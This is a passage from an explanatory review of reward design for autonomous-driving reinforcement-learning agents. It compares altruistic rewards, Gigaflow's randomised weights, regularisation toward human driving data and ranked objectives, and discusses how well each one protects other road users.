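The altruistic agent was worst at staying near the middle, even though its reward penalises being off centre. This may be because the penalty disappears when the gaps ahead and behind both exceed 40 m, and an agent rewarded for large gaps would often be in that position. If so, many of the 36 merges did no harm.

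The 45° agent also performed fairly well in heavier traffic. When the flow in the lane next to the ramp rose by a quarter, it still had no collisions, and merges with hard braking rose from 2 to 5 in 100.

### Making room for a merging car

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) had a car try to join a motorway where four trained agents drove among about 20 simulated human drivers. They deliberately made the scenario hard, with simulated humans following one another only half a second apart and agents that had to work together to open a gap. The merging car could not stop, so if nobody let it in, it hit a barrier at the end of the ramp.

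Most merges failed when the agents were selfish and a simulated human drove the merging car. More than a third still failed when the driver was another trained agent, which took more risks. A failed merge counts as a crash, so these results mostly measure whether the agents made room, not how often they hit anyone.

Agents whose reward counted outcomes for one another but not for human drivers did little better, and most merges by a human driver still failed. A company that trains its fleet to cooperate may therefore end up with cars that make room for each other but not for other road users.

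Agents that counted both groups did much better. Toghi and colleagues also tried making only one of the four agents altruistic, the one best placed to open a gap:

| Altruistic agents | Failed merges | Episodes with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

One considerate car was not enough here because the scene was designed to require more than one. On an ordinary motorway, a single driver can often let someone in by easing off.

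They trained agents at a range of angles and chose the angle with the lowest average of crashes and failed merges. The best angle lay between 0° and 90°, as it did for Poots, but the two experiments define the rewards so differently that their angles are not comparable.

*Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) describes a companion experiment that compared selfish agents (0°) with altruistic ones (45°) and assumed that every human driver was selfish. With selfish agents, the merging car usually crashed after about 220 m or got stuck on the ramp. With altruistic agents, it typically travelled about 450 m. In recordings from training, the altruistic agent nearest the ramp made room by moving to the lane on its left if that lane was free. If other cars blocked the lane, the agent slowed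 down and held back the traffic behind it.

The social value formula may deserve less credit than these results suggest. In the first experiment, the reward also included a bonus for a successful merge, which Toghi and colleagues say had about ten times as much influence as the other terms. The agents therefore learned mainly to help one car that the designers had picked out. They might not have done the same for a driver who wanted to change lanes, or for one who would have to brake behind them.

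Without the bonus, adding up other drivers' rewards could work against the merging car, for the same reason that a reward for average speed led other agents to block a ramp. Toghi and colleagues reduce the problem by giving nearby cars more weight, but this also gives more weight to a car just behind the agent.

### Who pays for the courtesy?

An agent that slows to let another driver merge delays the drivers behind it. Suppose the merging driver saves 20 seconds and ten followers lose 3 seconds each. A reward that counts only the merging driver's time favours letting them in, but one that counts everyone's time equally does not, because the followers lose 30 seconds in total.

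Toghi and colleagues checked for this by measuring how far all the vehicles travelled. Both human-driven and automated cars went further on average with altruistic agents than with selfish ones, even though some had to slow down. The slowdown also faded as it spread backwards, because the gaps between cars absorbed part of it. A few drivers may still have lost a lot, since these are averages. The difference in distance may also reflect the crashes, if episodes with selfish agents ended early because the merging car hit the barrier.

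In a stranger example from Sun and colleagues, a car is stuck behind an obstacle on a two-way road and needs to borrow the oncoming lane. A selfish car pulls out and makes the oncoming driver brake, while a courteous one waits. When they added another car behind and put a very high weight on courtesy to the oncoming driver, the courteous car reversed to stop the car behind from pulling out. The courtesy term didn't include the car behind, so the courteous car wasn't penalized for blocking it. Sun and colleagues accept that this may be impractical on real roads, and that it is hard to be courteous to many people at once.

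Penalizing the agent only for harm it causes helps somewhat, because the agent does not have to improve everyone's journey. But someone still has to decide whether one driver's hard braking is worse than a short delay for ten others.

The designer also has to guess what other drivers want. Speed is easy to measure, so designers often use it as a measure of other drivers' welfare. But a driver can be travelling at their preferred speed with another car half a second behind, and a reward based on speed would count them as satisfied. Poots's formula comes closer to measuring what a driver might mind, because it includes the size of the gap and the speed difference. It is still an assumption about what people prefer, and no drivers were asked to rate the merges.

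### Simulated drivers who give way

In all these experiments, formulas or other trained agents simulate the people the reward is meant to protect. An agent may learn to be considerate to these simulated drivers without learning how to treat anyone else.

Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, tested this by changing the settings of IDM and MOBIL to create three kinds of driver:

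| Setting | Aggressive | Moderate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap to the car ahead | 0.5 s | 1 s | 3 s |
| Politeness factor | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Braking they will force on a new follower | 12 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

They trained altruistic agents among each kind, and among a mixture, then tested them with the others. The tasks were joining and leaving a motorway. A safety check replaced any action that would have brought the time to collision below a limit.

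Altruism helped more as the human drivers became more aggressive. When drivers leave half-second gaps and never make room, another vehicle has to open the space. A considerate agent can add little when drivers already leave three-second gaps and give way.

Agents trained among conservative drivers did worst when they met aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues think these agents had learned to rely on the human drivers to make room, since those drivers always let the merging car in. An altruistic reward did not prevent this, because the human drivers in training already produced the good outcome that the agents were rewarded for. Agents trained among moderate or mixed drivers did much better in unfamiliar traffic.

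Even the aggressive drivers in this test brake without delay, and they do not get angry when a car keeps cutting in on them. Valiente and colleagues acknowledge that they did not learn their driver models from data on real people.

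## Do human driving data or ranked objectives work better than hand-tuned penalties?

Altruistic rewards depend on a designer's guess about what other drivers want. One alternative is to use recordings of human driving to push the agent to drive more like people. Another is to rank the objectives instead of adding them up, so that extra speed cannot make up for extra danger. Researchers propose both as improvements on hand-tuned rewards, but the largest hand-tuned system is hard to outperform.

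### Hand tuning at a very large scale

That system is Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Its agents drove 1.6 billion km in training, equivalent to about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. They learned entirely by self-play, without human data, on maps with up to 150 road users.

The reward adds up nine terms:

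| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the final goal | +1 |
| Collision | −(0 to 3), and −0.1 for each m/s of speed |
| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −(0 to 1) |
| Each comfort limit exceeded, per step | −(0 to 0.1) |
| Moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | +0.0025 per second |
| Reversing | Up to −0.0075 per second |
| Time spent moving | −0.000025 per second |
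| Lane position and direction | Small amounts each second |

Where the table gives a range, each simulated driver draws its own weight from it at random. The policy observes the weights of the car it is driving but not those of other cars, so one network drives both cautious and reckless cars, and each car has to cope with neighbours whose habits it cannot observe. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made some drivers worse. Up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. They wanted to produce a defensive driver that stays safe without other people's cooperation.

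Agents have much less reason to hurry under this reward than under most. The discount factor is 0.999 for each 0.3-second step, so a point loses half its value in about three and a half minutes, compared with seven seconds for CaRL. An agent with four goals left loses at most about 0.016 points by waiting one second. A collision at 10 m/s takes away 4 points at the highest collision weight and 1 at the lowest. Going immediately therefore scores better than waiting only if the crash risk is below about 0.4% at the highest weight or 1.6% at the lowest. The same rough calculation gave about 8% for CaRL. The team also kept red lights in training to ten seconds or less so that agents would not learn to run them to save time.

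To see how the weights affect driving style, the researchers drew 200 random sets of weights, ran the agent with each set in nuPlan scenes and grouped the resulting paths. Lane position, the precision required at waypoints and comfort explained much of the variation. With a low comfort weight, the agent took turns more aggressively. With a low weight on lane direction, it would make a U-turn to reach a goal behind it. The collision weight was not among the six most influential. The analysis covered only the agent's own path, so it doesn't show which weights make driving easier for the people around it.

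None of the nine terms covers time headway, near-misses or braking that the agent causes in others, and the comfort limits apply only to the agent's own motion. The agent's main incentive to leave other road users room is the risk that they might not react in time.

Gigaflow drove more than 3 million km between incidents in a test with the weights set for safety, while drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The simulated test was easier. The researchers removed the noise from the controls and made each car seem 10 cm larger on every side to its driver. The same careful policy also drove all 50 cars, so the result shows how well it drives among copies of itself.

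They also tested the agent in Waymax, where IDM controlled the other cars. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the agent's fault. They blamed more than half on IDM cars, some of which swerved into the agent. The agent covered about 7% more distance than the recorded human drivers, but the researchers don't report how hard other cars braked for it.

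Random weights seem to matter as much as the amount of training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that training agents by self-play for 100 billion steps did not by itself prepare them for other kinds of traffic, and it credits Gigaflow's random weights with solving the problem. Sisask and colleagues found that random weights varied their agents' driving, but the agents did not perform as well as Gigaflow's.

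### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues object that Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms, and that finding a reward that produces human-like driving takes a lot of labour. Their own reward gives an agent 1 point for reaching its goal and takes away 1 for colliding or leaving the road, with no other rewards or penalties. The agent has to learn everything else about good driving from recordings of people.

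They first train a network, called the anchor, to predict a human driver's next action. In the main experiment it learns from 200 nine-second clips of a Waymo car under manual control, or 30 minutes of driving. They then freeze the anchor and train a new agent by self-play for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving. During this training, the agent incurs a penalty for departing from the anchor:

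penalty = λ × Σ τ(a) × log[τ(a) / π(a)]

Here τ(a) is the probability that the anchor gives to action a in the current situation, π(a) is the agent's probability for the same action, and the sum runs over all actions. This sum, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares how likely the anchor and the agent are to take each action, then averages the comparisons using the anchor's probabilities as weights. It is zero when the two behave identically. The weight λ is 0.075. The penalty applies in the situations the agent gets into, which may not appear in the recordings.

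Suppose people at a junction wait 90% of the time and go 10% of the time. An agent that goes 99% of the time has a divergence of 3.8, because it almost never does what people usually do. The formula penalizes occasional rudeness much less. If people cut in once in 1,000 similar situations and the agent does so once in 10, the divergence is only 0.10.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the agents in 10,000 unseen scenes where the other road users replayed recorded human trajectories:

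| Human data used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data had little further effect on them. A model trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%.

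The other results are less impressive. With 30 minutes of human data, collisions that did not count as the agent's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. This may be because the agent drove more slowly and replayed cars ran into it from behind. The agent also left the road more than twice as often. It reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in 96.8% of scenes, compared with 96.7% for the agent without human data.

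### Less hurry and milder crashes

In representative videos from Cornelisse and colleagues, agents trained without human data threaded through narrow gaps and swerved around other vehicles. Agents trained with it kept longer following distances, avoided cutting in and yielded at junctions. Other drivers would notice these changes most, but the evidence for them is limited to the videos. The researchers did not count cut-ins or measure time headway.

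Agents without human data hurried more. Their average drive lasted 3.8 seconds, compared with 6.4 seconds for agents with human data. They were also an average of 13.3 m ahead of or behind the human driver's position along the route, and human data reduced this to 5.6 m.

As with CaRL, discounting encourages agents to hurry. The discount factor is again 0.99 per tenth of a second, so reaching the goal is worth 0.68 points after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4. Assuming any crash happens immediately, an agent would score more by accepting a crash risk of up to about 9% than by arriving 2.6 seconds later. Cornelisse and colleagues also blame discounting, and point out that people try to arrive on time rather than as soon as possible.

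Human data also seems to have made the at-fault collisions less severe. Without it, 23.3% of them changed the speed of the agent's car by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), compared with 2.0% when it was used. The risk of serious injury rises substantially above that level. The exact figures are doubtful because the reported average change without human data is 2.1 m/s, while the reported shares of severe and moderate crashes imply an average of at least 2.5 m/s.

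This measure is also a poor indicator of harm to people outside the car. By the researchers' formula, a 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s changes speed by only about 0.5 m/s, so the collision would count as very mild.

### Earlier and larger anchors

The method comes from Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learking*. They worried that agents trained only among copies of themselves might drive closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow. They also used 30 minutes of human driving, but their slow simulator limited training to 140 million steps. In unseen scenes with replayed traffic, the human data cut the collision rate from 27.3% to 14.7%, which is still very high.

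Their recordings contained errors. When the simulator replayed the human drivers' estimated actions, the cars left the road more than 12% of the time. The trained agents left the road in 2–4% of cases. They learned to ignore many of the errors because leaving the road meant losing the reward for reaching the goal.

In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a much larger anchor, trained on many more recordings and able to observe the whole scene. They also reversed the KL divergence, so that it is weighted by the agent's own probabilities. In the cutting-in example, the reversal raises the divergence from 0.10 to 0.37, so their version should more strongly discourage actions that people hardly ever take.

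They found that a reward for reaching the goal encourages agents to accelerate unnaturally, and that a good anchor makes this reward unnecessary. They scored how closely the agents' driving matched recordings, on a scale where higher is more realistic:

| Training | Realism |
|---|---|
| Goal reward and crash penalties, no anchor | 0.70 |
| The same, with the anchor | 0.73 |
| Crash penalties and the anchor, no goal reward | 0.74 |

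The differences are small, but the last row is important because its agent gets no progress reward. The agent still makes progress because the people in the recordings did.

A high realism score does not necessarily mean considerate driving. Chang and colleagues describe a scene in which their agent scored lower because it legally drove straight on where the recorded driver had turned into a car park. Where sensor errors made recorded cars appear to collide, agents score higher if they repeat the collision.

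### Bad habits and unresponsive traffic

People tailgate, and an agent trained to resemble them may tailgate too. If drivers in the recordings usually follow at 0.8 seconds, the KL penalty discourages a two-second headway as well as a very short one. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's agents learned to stay on the road despite bad examples, but their reward would not similarly correct tailgating that never led to a crash.

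The choice of drivers therefore matters. Cornelisse and colleagues used only the recordings of Waymo's own car, driven by an expert, partly because they could not vouch for the drivers around it. Their data probably gives the agent better habits than recordings of ordinary traffic would. *TerraZero* (2026) objects more broadly that tying an agent to recordings stops self-play from exploring freely beyond them. That limit could keep the agent from becoming more considerate than the people it copies.

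Because replayed drivers can't react, Cornelisse and colleagues also ran their 200 difficult scenes with IDM cars. The benefit of human data was smaller there:

| Human data used | At fault, replayed traffic | At fault, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

In IDM traffic, the difference between no data and three hours of data is small enough that it could be due to chance. The difference may be small because IDM vehicles brake promptly, which protects a pushy agent, or because part of the benefit of the data comes from fitting in with recorded trajectories rather than with drivers in general. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

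Another experiment shows that agents can do very well in replayed traffic but worse among drivers who respond to them. Agents trained directly among replayed cars had at-fault rates of 0.2–0.3% in that traffic, but 0.8–1.2% when copies of the agent drove the other cars.

### Ranking objectives instead of adding them

With human data, designers don't have to choose a weight for every objective. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the objectives separate and ranks them in the order safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Safety covers collisions and leaving the road, while risk covers getting too close to other vehicles. A lower objective counts only when the options are about equal on the higher ones.

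Suppose an agent at a junction has three choices, with invented scores:

| Choice | Risk | Progress | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out in front of a car | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Wait for a gap, then go | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward adds the two scores, pulling out scores highest because the extra progress makes up for the danger. Under a strict ranking, the car compares risk first and stays put. It would stay put even if waiting for a gap were only very slightly riskier, so it might never cross. Abouelazm and colleagues identify this problem and solve it with a tolerance. Choices that differ by no more than the tolerance count as equal, and the car compares them on the next objective. With a tolerance of 0.2, pulling out is still too risky, but staying put and waiting for a gap tie on risk, so the car waits for a gap because that makes more progress.

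Their method compares more than single scores. For each action and each objective, a network predicts a range of possible returns, from unlucky outcomes to lucky ones. After putting these returns on a common scale, it calculates

score of an action = −average of (best return available − action's return)

where the average runs over the points in the range, from worst luck to best. An action that is usually good but sometimes disastrous therefore loses points for the bad outcomes. The agent goes through the objectives in order and drops actions that do worse than another by more than the tolerance. At the end, it picks at random from those that remain. The ranking also shapes training, because the network learns the value of progress only from actions that passed the higher objectives.

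The agents drove through junctions without traffic lights in CARLA, using a camera and a laser scanner. The comparison agent used the same learning method but combined the same objectives in a weighted sum.

| Result | Weighted sum | Ranking, tolerance 0.4 | Ranking, tolerance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, half-full traffic | 24.8% | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| Collisions, three-quarters full | 47.2% | 40.3% | 31.4% |
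| Collisions, full traffic | 53.8% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Success, half-full traffic | 73.7% | 76.3% | 81.6% |
| Success, three-quarters full | 51.3% | 58.0% | 67.9% |
| Success, full traffic | 43.4% | 45.5% | 63.7% |

With the tighter tolerance, the ranking reduced collisions by about a third in the two busier conditions, and more drives succeeded. In full traffic, the total penalty for risk fell by 37%, so the agent probably had fewer or milder near-misses. Its results also varied much less between training runs.

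The ranking still needs tuning. At a tolerance of 0.4, it barely reduced collisions in full traffic. Instead of weighing progress against risk, the designer has to make much the same judgment about how much extra risk is too small to matter.

The weighted sum may also have been a weak baseline. It used the weights from the group's 2025 risk reward, and the agent trained on that reward in the earlier study crashed in 38.8% of runs in dense traffic, close to the ranked agent's 35.3%. This comparison is rough because the two studies may differ in other ways, but both crash rates are far too high for public roads.

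### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking protects only the outcomes it includes, and this one doesn't include braking by other drivers. The risk objective rewards keeping clear of other vehicles, but a following driver can brake hard and still remain at a comfortable distance. The order of the objectives can also disadvantage that driver. Comfort ranks last, so the agent should accept harsh braking of its own whenever this improves its progress by more than the tolerance.

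If induced braking were added to the list below progress, it would not stop the agent from cutting in when this saved a meaningful amount of time. If it were placed above progress, it could rule out any merge that made someone brake by more than the tolerance, however long the agent had already waited, so the agent might never merge in dense traffic.

### Comparing the three

No study cited here tests all three approaches in the same traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues compared human data with a minimal reward, so their result does not show that human data beats careful tuning. Abouelazm and colleagues compared a ranking with a weighted sum, but not with human data. The crash rates aren't comparable across studies either, because Gigaflow drove 3 million km among copies of itself, while the ranked agents used sensor data at deliberately difficult junctions.

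Gigaflow has the strongest record for avoiding crashes, and its random weights and erratic drivers address the danger that an agent will rely on others to give way. Human data has the best evidence of less pushy driving, though much of it is on video. Training with human data took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor, compared with about 1,900 processor-hours for Gigaflow. Ranked objectives have the weakest evidence of protecting other drivers, because their tests measured collisions and the agent's own objectives.

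Human data can also teach an agent to leave room for a follower without anyone having to define or measure the follower's discomfort. This works only if the recorded drivers left room themselves and the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the reward for arriving early.

The methods can also be combined. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adjusting Gigaflow's weights until its driving matches that of an ideal recorded driver. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest adding Gigaflow's inattentive drivers to their training, which might make their agents more cautious.
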